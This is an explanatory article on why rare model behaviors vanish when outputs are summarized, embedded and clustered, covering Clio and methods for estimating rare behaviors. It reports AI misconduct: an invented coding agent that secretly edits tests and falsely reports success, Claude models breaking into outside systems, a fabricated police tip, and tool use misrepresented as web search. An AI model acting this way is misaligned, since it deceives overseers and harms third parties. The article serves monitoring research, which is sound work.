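# Rare behaviors lost when model outputs are clustered or summarized

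## How large sets of model outputs are condensed, and where rare behavior drops out

Developers and researchers who study a language model often have far more of its outputs than anyone can read. An output is anything the model produced, from a one-line reply to the transcript of an agent run, which is the full record of what the model did while it worked through a task with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. To learn what a collection of outputs contains, analysts usually condense it with the help of another model. Software summarizes each output, groups similar summaries and names each group, and the analysts read the names. This works well for finding what is common but badly for finding rare behavior. A behavior is rare if its prevalence, the share of outputs in which it appears, is very low, whatever its consequences.

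In an invented example, a company has 100,000 transcripts of an agent that fixes software bugs. After each fix, the agent runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. In 20 of the transcripts, a prevalence of 0.02%, the agent fails to repair the code, secretly edits a test so that the failing code passes, and reports success to the user. These 20 cases occur in unrelated jobs, such as fixing a payment form or a weather app. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need roughly four years of full-time work to read everything, so the company condenses the transcripts instead.

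### The usual sequence, with Clio as the model case

In December 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed account of such a system in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to learn how people use Claude without having staff read private conversations, and they compare the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate. They applied the system to one million conversations from the free and individual paid versions of Claude's website. Earlier tools from the company Nomic and from Lam and colleagues, which they cite, also embed, cluster and summarize text.

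Clio first extracts attributes, called "facets", from every conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a model writes a facet summary, which is a short answer to a question such as what task the user wanted done. For one of the bug-fixing transcripts, the summary might be "fix a date-parsing error in a calendar app", which would be accurate whether or not the agent had changed the test.

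Next, Clio turns one of these written facets into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A separate model, trained on a very large number of pairs of related texts, computes the embedding so that related texts get similar numbers and unrelated texts get different ones. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions instead of two. "Fix a date-parsing error" would lie close to "correct the time zone in a scheduling tool" and far from "write a wedding speech". Because Clio embeds the summary and not the conversation, details that the summary omits can't affect where the summary lies on the map.

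Clustering divides the points into groups, called clusters, whose members lie near one another. Clio uses a standard algorithm named k-means, where k is the number of clusters that the analyst wants:

1. The algorithm places k centers among the points.
2. It assigns every point to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average position of the points assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

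K-means reduces the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centers. It assigns every point to exactly one cluster, however badly the point fits, because it has no category for outliers.

A model then reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a short description of what they have in common. A million conversations yield thousands of titles, too many to scan, so Clio groups the clusters under broader headings, with a few dozen at the top. For instance, a cluster on cancer immunology research can fall under a heading about explaining science and doing academic research. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or a two-dimensional map and color it by other facets, such as the fraction of conversations in which Claude refused a request.

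Clio's final report describes the large patterns. Tamkin and colleagues found, for example, that web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of the conversations. They put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81. In a test on synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the known topic categories with 94% accuracy. The method therefore has trouble with rare behavior even though it performs well in general.

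### Frequency and consequence

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio finds only patterns that run across many conversations, so it is no help in finding rare ones, even those that might have serious consequences, like one isolated case of extreme misuse. They classify this as a fundamental limitation, inherent in Clio's purpose, and distinguish it from operational faults that better models or prompts might fix. Some of those faults also affect rare cases, because k-means can group outlying topics poorly and a broad label can obscure an important subtopic. They add that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent. If the company in the example receives a report that doesn't mention edited tests, it has learned very little about whether the agent edits tests.

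Part of the loss is deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Clio* (2024), the post announcing the system, that a topic must reach a minimum number of users or conversations before analysts see it, since a topic that only a few people raise could identify them. Staff who use Clio to enforce Anthropic's usage policy work without that threshold, but they still work with clusters, which are little help with an event that happened once.

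The size of a cluster measures frequency, but readers can easily mistake a list sorted by size for a ranking by importance. Sometimes frequency is the evidence. Clio found a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the repetition led investigators to a network of automated accounts, which they removed. In other cases frequency means little. Enough users asked Claude to count the r's in "strawberry" to form their own cluster, though the question had no bearing on safety.

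At the other extreme, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real computer systems of outside organizations in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found these four and no others as severe. At about one per 120 million transcripts, such incidents would not be noticed in any ranking by frequency.

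### A false tip to the police

A smaller incident shows how important a single transcript can be. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about a real unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action.

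Claude was running an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report, which describes the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any "destructive" submission, but did not forbid submitting forms altogether. One of the pages described a killing and invited tips. Claude wrote, in the first person, that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a perpetrator.

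Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. A filter had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

Anthropic discovered the tip in a review of old transcripts that began on July 23 with its cybersecurity tests. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on local and national press reports, dates the discovery to September 28. It attributes the ten-week delay to the order of the review, in which tests that Anthropic considered lower-risk, including this one, came last. Clustering plays no part in that account, and there is no reason to blame it for the delay.

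A condensing step would have to preserve the kind of page and the content of two or three sentences, because those details made this run serious. A facet summary could accurately read "fills in a form on a randomly selected web page", but that would also describe many harmless runs of the same test. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Novaknown objects that the spam filter, not Anthropic, kept the impact small, which seems fair in the Philadelphia case. In either view, the harm depended on events outside the transcript, so an analyst could not have judged it from how often the behavior occurred.

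### Four shapes of rarity

Most large collections have a long tail of kinds of behavior that each occur rarely. Two equally common behaviors can be distributed quite differently through the data, and that distribution determines which step loses them and what might recover them.

Methods that depend on repetition cannot find a behavior that occurs only once, like the false tip. A person or model has to examine that particular transcript, either because they examine every transcript or because this one looks unusual.

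A small tight group consists of a few outputs that closely resemble one another. For example, Novaknown relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. Summaries of those runs would probably be nearly identical, and their embeddings would lie close together. Clustering can find such a group if the clusters are fine enough. It loses the group when the number of clusters, k, is so small that the 20 points join a larger neighbor, or when the group has fewer outputs or users than the minimum the software requires to keep a cluster.

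The 20 transcripts with edited tests in the invented example are scattered cases. The one about the payment form lies among other payment jobs, the one about the weather app among other weather apps, and no two of the 20 are neighbors. Raising k does not help, because it only splits the payment jobs into smaller clusters of payment jobs. The scatter depends on the question behind the facet summary. If the model had answered "Did the agent change any tests, and why?" for each transcript, the same 20 might have formed a tight group, but an analyst would have to suspect that agents were changing tests before asking that question.

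Finally, a behavior can be rare overall but concentrated in one model or one task. Suppose that all 20 edits came from a new version of the agent, which produced only 400 of the 100,000 transcripts. The prevalence across the whole collection is still 0.02%, but within the new version it is 5%. Comparing the versions would reveal this difference, which the pooled figure hides. The four break-ins were concentrated in a somewhat similar way. All of them occurred in tests built by one outside partner, and Anthropic found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts, compared with one per 120 million in the wider search.

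These shapes can overlap. The 20 edits could all come from one version of the agent and still be scattered over 20 topics. Comparing versions could then reveal the edits even though a map of topics would not.

### Where the 20 transcripts can disappear

Condensing does not delete anything from the company's disks. What goes missing is any sign, in the material that analysts actually read, that would lead them to open one of the 20 transcripts. The steps run in order, and each works mainly on what the step before it passed along, so a better clustering algorithm cannot restore a detail that the summary left out. The 20 can disappear at any of these points:

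1. Collection: the company samples too few transcripts and catches one of the 20, or none.
2. Facet summary: the model describes the job that the user requested and omits the edited test.
3. Embedding: the summary mentions the edit, but the topic of the job still largely determines where the point lies.
4. Clustering: k-means assigns each case to the big cluster for its topic.
5. Size limit: the 20 do form a cluster, and the software discards it as too small.
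6. Labeling: the model sees a sample of the cluster without an edited test in it, or writes a title that fits only the majority.
7. Hierarchy: a cluster of edited tests ends up under a heading such as "debugging and testing".
8. Report: the model that writes the overview spends its space on the largest clusters.
9. Reading: the analyst opens a handful of transcripts from each cluster, and none of the 20 is among them.

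## How many outputs it takes for a rare behavior to appear

If the company in the example reads a random 1,000 of its 100,000 transcripts, it will probably find none of the 20 edited tests. An analyst therefore has to work out how likely a behavior was to appear in the data before concluding that summarizing or clustering hid it.

### The chance of at least one case

Let p be the prevalence of a behavior and n the number of outputs, each drawn independently. A single output lacks the behavior with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one case is therefore:

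1 − (1 − p)^n

For the edited tests, p is 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 transcripts contains a case about 18% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 does about 86% of the time. The chance reaches 95% when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is close to −3 and, for small p, the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p, or 15,000 transcripts for the edited tests.

Statisticians use the same equation in reverse as the "rule of three". If n outputs contain no case, the prevalence is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A company that reads 1,000 transcripts and finds no edited test can conclude only that the prevalence is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 300 cases in the whole collection. This limit assumes that the readers recognize every case, and it is higher if they miss some.

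| Prevalence | Chance of a case in 1,000 outputs | Outputs for a 95% chance of a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.02% | 18% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 30 million |

At the rate of Anthropic's four break-ins, about one per 120 million transcripts, the same 95% would take 360 million.

### Why outputs from one prompt count for less

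The formula assumes that outputs are independent, but outputs from the same prompt, user or project are not, because whatever makes the behavior likely in one is usually present in the others.

Suppose that one bug-fixing job in 1,000 involves a bug the agent can't repair. The agent edits a test in 20% of its attempts at such a job, and never on other jobs. The prevalence across all jobs is again 0.02%. If the company collects 15,000 transcripts from 15,000 different jobs, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one edited test. If it instead runs 15 jobs 1,000 times each, it gets the same number of transcripts but has only a 1.5% chance, because at least one of the 15 jobs must involve an unrepairable bug. If one does, the company would see about 200 edited tests and estimate the prevalence at 1.3%, more than sixty times too high.

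Survey statisticians correct for the correlation between outputs from the same prompt by dividing the total number of outputs, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is that correlation. Here ρ is about 0.2, so the 15,000 transcripts from 15 jobs provide about as much information as 75 independent ones. An analyst looking for unknown behavior is more likely to find it by taking one transcript from each of many users or projects than by taking many transcripts from a few.

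### Estimating how much remains unseen

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the prevalence of a behavior the analyst is already looking for. An analyst who doesn't know which kinds of failure exist can still estimate how often new ones will appear by using the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The estimate is the number of outputs whose kind occurs exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. It approximates the "missing mass", the probability that the next output will be of a kind not yet seen.

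For example, the company sorts 200 failed transcripts by kind of failure. Twelve kinds occur repeatedly and account for 190 of the transcripts, while ten kinds occur once each. The estimated chance that the next failed transcript will show a new kind of failure is therefore 10/200, or 5%. This works because any of the 200 transcripts could have arrived last, and the last one would have shown a new kind of failure only if no other transcript shared it. That is true of ten of them.

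The estimate covers all unseen kinds together and is too coarse to rule out any particular one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz in which the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. With 15,000 outputs, the margin at 95% confidence is still over one percentage point, more than fifty times the prevalence of the edited tests.

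The result also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping outputs by wording separates paraphrases, which inflates the number of kinds seen once and therefore the estimate. Grouping too broadly is more dangerous. If the company files every edited test under "debugging problem", that kind will be common from the first day and the estimate will be misleadingly low.

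*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to deciding when to stop testing an agent. A developer who recalculates an ordinary confidence limit after every session will eventually get a low value by chance and stop too early. The paper's method gives an upper limit on the missing mass that holds at every point in testing simultaneously, with 95% confidence, so the developer can check it as often as they like.

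Researchers used 5,001 real sessions with coding agents to test a method for certifying an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. A judge model, a language model that decides whether an output shows a described behavior, looked for concrete failures in the 1,033 sessions with low success scores. The researchers clustered its descriptions into 538 kinds of failure, more than one for every two low-scoring sessions, which is a very long tail of rare failures. In repeated draws from these data, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started near 15% and fell only slowly to below 10%. With perfect labels, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was under 10%.

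Li and colleagues add that the framework does not weight failures by how much harm they cause. A new way of misnaming a variable counts as much as a new way of deleting a customer's database. They consider this a limit of any method based on sampling, because an event too rare to appear in a sample can still cause unbounded harm.

### Forecasting from prompts that have not failed yet

Running one prompt many times measures how close it comes to producing a known behavior, though it is a poor way to discover unknown ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base a forecasting method on a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response sampled from the model shows a given behavior. Many queries that look harmless after one response have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a large deployment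 often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones.

Jones and colleagues forecast these extremes as follows:

1. They collect an evaluation set, for instance 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. They measure the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
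4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. They extend the line to shares too small for the evaluation set to contain, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a broad class of distributions, the upper tail approaches a form called the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by the same factor. If the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the top 1 in 1,000 has 1%, the factor is two thirds, and the forecast is 4.6% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 13% for the top 1 in 100,000.

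The line yields three forecasts. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all n queries, where p is each query's elicitation probability. The aggregate risk can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability. For example, 100,000 queries with a probability of 0.005% each have a 99% chance of producing at least one bad response.

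For the main test, a model generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among as many as 90,000, then compared the forecast with the true maximum. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, rather than of every answer that would help an attacker.

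Their forecasts of worst-query risk fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86%, but that figure is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. The gap was wider for forecasts of behavior frequency. The new method was off by a factor of six or seven, and the baseline by a factor of thousands.

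A second test used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasting matters most when no evaluation prompt has yet raised the probability of the misaligned action above 50%. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

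The method seems useful for a developer who already suspects a behavior. The developer could rerun several hundred repair jobs many times each, record how often the agent edits a test in each job, and forecast what would happen over 100,000 jobs. But someone would first have to think of checking for edited tests. The forecasts rely on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' queries differ from the evaluation set. They also did not check any forecast at the scale of millions or billions of queries, because finding the true answer would have required too much computation.

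### Simulating a deployment

Another way to collect more relevant outputs before release is to reuse real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and judge models count the known kinds. After release, the same judge models score real traffic, which shows how accurate the predictions were.

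OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, with errors roughly ten times larger in the worst cases. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

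The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A larger sample of conversations would not have corrected such errors, since the formula for n assumes the sample comes from the same conditions as the deployment.

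OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is close to the limit the rule of three gives for a sample of 600,000. Discovering an unknown behavior requires more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues, who searched for new misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real traffic, assumed that the audit would notice any kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times. A sample of about 700,000 is nearly certain to contain ten cases of a behavior only if its prevalence is at least 1 in 35,000, which gives about 20 expected cases. By this standard, the company would need all of its 100,000 transcripts to be confident that they included ten edited tests.

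The assumption about the audit is mostly untested. The only example is calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behavior was fairly common. The sample is too small to catch much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

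### Searching for prompts that produce the behavior

When a random sample contains no cases, researchers can instead look for inputs that make the behavior more common, though these are hard to find. If the agent edits tests in 0.02% of all jobs but in 5% of jobs where the repair is impossible, then running 60 of those jobs gives about the same 95% chance of seeing at least one case as running 15,000 jobs chosen at random.

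For *WeirdChat* (2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues at the research organization Transluce searched six open-weight models for behaviors that a single user message can trigger. One method used the model's internals to gradually change a prompt so that the behavior became more likely. The other needed only the model's replies, and generated and tested a very large number of prompts. A judge model checked whether each reply showed the behavior. The researchers then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more replies to estimate how often each pattern triggered the behavior.

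The resulting catalog contains over 1,300 behavior patterns and over 175,000 transcripts. Some behaviors are odd but harmless, such as making up a name for the user or answering an English question in Russian. Others are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. The behaviors appear in anywhere from about 1% of replies to nearly all of them, so a few hundred replies to the right prompt are enough to reproduce even the rarer ones.

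These rates are elicitation probabilities for prompts found by a search, and they don't measure how often users send such prompts. A behavior that appears in half of the replies to one strange message may never occur in real use. Jones and colleagues raise this objection to searches in general, and add that a search can miss a behavior by exploring the wrong kinds of prompt. Finding the behavior proves that the model can produce it and provides examples to study, but when a search finds nothing, the rule of three can't be used to set an upper limit on the behavior's rate, because the rule requires a random sample.

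### Estimating very small probabilities

Some methods produce rare cases more often and still keep track of their original probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, importance sampling. Researchers draw outputs from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an altered model edits tests in 10% of its runs, and each of those runs is 500 times less likely under the original model, the original rate is 10% divided by 500, or 0.02%. To calculate the weights, researchers need the model's output probabilities, which companies often don't disclose.

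*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for estimating the probability of a rare behavior using only prompts and replies. It breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. The researchers used it to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies to prompts from a fixed random source. They built each prompt from 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) using a second, usually smaller model.

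One test used RareTrap to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, writes a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies exceeded 878 tokens. It made small changes to the prompts behind those replies and kept only variants whose replies also exceeded 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new replies exceeded 1,719 tokens, and repeating the process with that cutoff raised the next one to 8,118. In the last set, where every reply exceeded 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached 20,000. Multiplying the fractions gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, after 3,700 runs. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply on average, far too few for a reliable estimate.

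Across 12 models, the estimates ranged from about 0.02% to 100%, and each took between 200 and 3,700 runs. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain random sampling in four settings, and RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. They don't claim that it is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they checked. They also warn that the figures don't estimate how common the behaviors are in deployment, since replacing the model that shapes the prompts changed some figures by up to a factor of 100.

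Reply length suits this procedure because it increases gradually, so each round has something to select for. An agent either edits a test or doesn't, so before the company could use RareTrap, it would have to devise a graded score for how close the agent came to editing one. The score could be based on whether the agent opened the test file, considered changing it, or changed it and then reversed the change.

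## What one-line summaries and embeddings keep of each output

Even if the company has all 100,000 transcripts, including the 20 with edited tests, it can lose all 20 before it runs a clustering algorithm. The algorithm works on embeddings of short summaries, and what those summaries include depends on which question the summarizing model answers and how much of the transcript each answer has to cover.

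### The question behind the summary

For their main survey of how people use Claude, Tamkin and colleagues chose the facet "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" A model can answer that question fully without mentioning anything Claude did. Clio doesn't use its other facets to group conversations, so they can't make up for this.

In the transcript about the payment form, the agent tries three repairs and a test fails each time. It then changes the value that the test expects and tells the user that the bug is fixed. Both of these facet summaries are accurate:

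| Question | Facet summary |
|---|---|
| What task did the user request? | Fix the card-number check in a payment form |
| What did the agent do, and what did it report? | Tried three repairs that failed, changed the test's expected value, reported the bug as fixed |

Only the summary of conduct mentions the edited test, and even a summary of conduct could omit it. For example, "Edited two files and ran the tests until they passed" would also be accurate.

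The wording of the summaries also affects whether the 20 scattered cases cluster together. If one summary mentions card numbers and another mentions weather icons, their embeddings will probably follow those topics. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing agents that is meant to prevent this. A model writes two lines of about ten words for each action, one on what the agent did and one on why. The prompt forbids the names of libraries, files and functions, and warns that rare nouns "dominate embedding space and create spurious clusters". In this style, all 20 edits might read "Changed an expected value in a test / For making the test suite pass", and their embeddings would then form a tight group. The summaries seem to matter, because when the researchers embedded the raw text instead, the first misbehaving action in one dataset fell from about 3rd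 to 31st in the review order.

Such general wording also removes details that can make an action serious, such as the kind of page in the case of the false police tip. The line about motive is also a guess, and the agent's own explanation can mislead the summarizing model. One agent in the *Hodoscope* data justified a change by citing "historical tests" that did not exist. A summary that repeated this excuse would group the change with routine maintenance.

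### One embedding per transcript or one per action

An analyst could skip the summary and embed the whole transcript. Many embedding models compute a list of numbers for each token and then average the lists, which is called pooling. Software that splits long texts into chunks can average the chunks' embeddings in the same way. This averaging nearly erases a single odd step in the transcript.

Suppose that a transcript has 50 chunks, each with an embedding of length 1. The 49 ordinary chunks all point in one direction, and the chunk with the edited test points at a right angle to them. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between embeddings, is 1 for two that point the same way and 0 for two at a right angle. The averaged embedding has this cosine similarity with an ordinary transcript, in which all 50 chunks point the same way:

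49 / √(49² + 1²) ≈ 0.9998

The embeddings of the two transcripts differ by just over one degree. Ordinary transcripts differ far more, since some are about payment forms and others about weather apps. Searching for the edit doesn't help, because the averaged embedding has a similarity of only 0.02 with the embedding of the edited test. Assuming a right angle also exaggerates how much the edit differs from the rest of the transcript, because changing a test resembles changing other code. If the odd chunk had a similarity of 0.7 with the rest, the similarity between the two transcripts would be 0.9999.

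Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version of this. Let the distance between two embeddings be 1 minus their cosine similarity. If k chunks have an average distance P from one another, their average distance from the pooled embedding is:

1 − √(1 − P(k − 1)/k)

The more varied the chunks, the worse the pooled embedding represents them. In the example, P is 0.04 and the formula gives an average distance of about 0.02. The average is this low even though the edited test is 0.98 away from the pooled embedding, because the 49 ordinary chunks are each only 0.0002 away.

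Real embedding models process a text as a whole, so Gao and colleagues also tested them directly. They lengthened sentences by repeating them or by adding other sentences, then checked whether a search still returned the same nearest neighbor. It almost always did after repetition, even at ten times the length, but adding other sentences lowered the rate to about 70%, and it fell further as the text grew. Varied content therefore does more damage than length, and an agent transcript is varied because it mixes reading, editing, testing and reporting. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) reports that embedding models fine-tuned to compare texts are less likely than their base models to give different texts nearly the same average, but this doesn't show that an embedding would preserve one odd step in fifty.

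The position of the step in the output also affects how well an embedding represents it. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied their order. In both models they tested, the document's embedding represented whichever article came first better than the others. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the embedding of a full text had a similarity of 0.87 with its beginning, 0.75 with its middle and 0.73 with its end. An agent that edits a test only after its repairs have failed does so late in the transcript, so the embedding may represent that edit less well than earlier steps.

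The embedding model may not receive the edit. Both models in the Wikipedia experiment accept at most 8,192 tokens, and some software cuts off any text past the limit. In one of the *Hodoscope* datasets, an action and its result averaged about 11,000 characters, so three such pairs would reach that limit.

Embedding each action separately, as Zhong and colleagues do, gives the edited test its own point. At 50 actions per transcript, the company would have five million points, and if each edit is one action, only 1 in 250,000 would show an edited test. Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 summarizing and embedding 11,855 actions. At that rate, five million would cost roughly $15,000. Clio's run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, though the models and the lengths of text were different. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, and those that Zhong and colleagues tried worked about as well.

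A single action also lacks context. Changing the expected value in a test is legitimate if the user asked for new behavior, and only the request and the failed repairs show that this case is different. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes, and found the correct fix there instead of working it out. When they showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, it labeled the action "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they described the exploit. A compromise is to show the summarizing model the request and the preceding actions, but have it describe only the current action, in general terms.

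### What general embeddings represent well and badly

Even a good summary can lose its most important detail when a model embeds it. General-purpose embeddings represent subject matter better than finer distinctions. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) measured this on 1.6 million scientific papers, using citations to sort them into sub-fields and then into narrower research agendas, such as studies of one type of star with one observing technique. With four embedding models, 45–52% of a paper's ten nearest neighbors belonged to the same sub-field, but only 15–21% shared its agenda. Both figures are far above chance, and some agendas have too few papers to fill ten places, which lowers the second figure even for a good embedding. Still, many neighbors shared a paper's sub-field but not its agenda. In the same way, the summary of an output that edited the tests could be surrounded by summaries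 of honest repairs.

Embeddings are weaker still on negation and on who did what to whom. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of paraphrases and changed the meaning of one sentence while keeping most of its words. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it places the paraphrase. Across 29 models, the failure rate was 21% for swapped roles, 29% for an added negation and 31% for a word replaced by its opposite. The best models did much better than the worst. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one model gives a sentence a similarity of 0.82 with its paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation.

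Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working safety check that used embeddings to detect whether a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. The check flagged rewrites whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 harmful changes. In one, "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug", but the two full sentences had a similarity of 0.96. The embedding did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on changed quantities. The threshold was part of the problem, since the check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but no other threshold did much better than chance.

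Embeddings sometimes do keep the distinction. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two strongest models scored the paraphrase as closer to the original 79–90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. His samples are small, with ten pairs per condition, but they suggest that a good embedding can contain a difference in meaning that differences in wording normally outweigh.

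This is a problem for the edited tests. The summary "Changed the test to match the requested behavior" describes honest work, but replacing "requested" with "faulty" makes it describe cheating. The embeddings of these two summaries are probably much closer together than those of a payment form and a weather app.

### Embeddings built around a chosen property

Some embedding models accept an instruction about what to represent, so the company could ask for embeddings that reflect how the agent worked and ignore the type of app. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on 1,000 written solutions to school math problems. They instructed the model to represent the style of reasoning, but the clusters still followed content, with groups for problems about time, money and counting objects.

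Further training can make a model follow such instructions more closely. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) describes models trained to find arguments for or against a claim. They got better at finding the requested side but worse at staying on the topic of the claim, a failure the paper calls "topical collapse". An analyst who wants topic to count for less might accept that loss.

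Jiang and colleagues propose a different kind of embedding, built with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs. The researchers run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest value that each of 65,536 features reaches on any token. Because they take the maximum and not the average, a feature that is active on a single token keeps its full value, however long the text is.

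An analyst can also discard features unrelated to the question. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the math solutions fell into groups by style, such as those written with "first" and "then" and those that argued with "so" and "since". These groups were not especially clean. A model that saw only the cluster descriptions assigned 55–75% of the texts to their original clusters, compared with 42–98% for ordinary embeddings.

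The features can also represent what a text does rather than what it is about. In a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned one that repeated itself. The same distinction matters for the company, because thousands of honest transcripts discuss tests and only 20 show an agent tampering with one.

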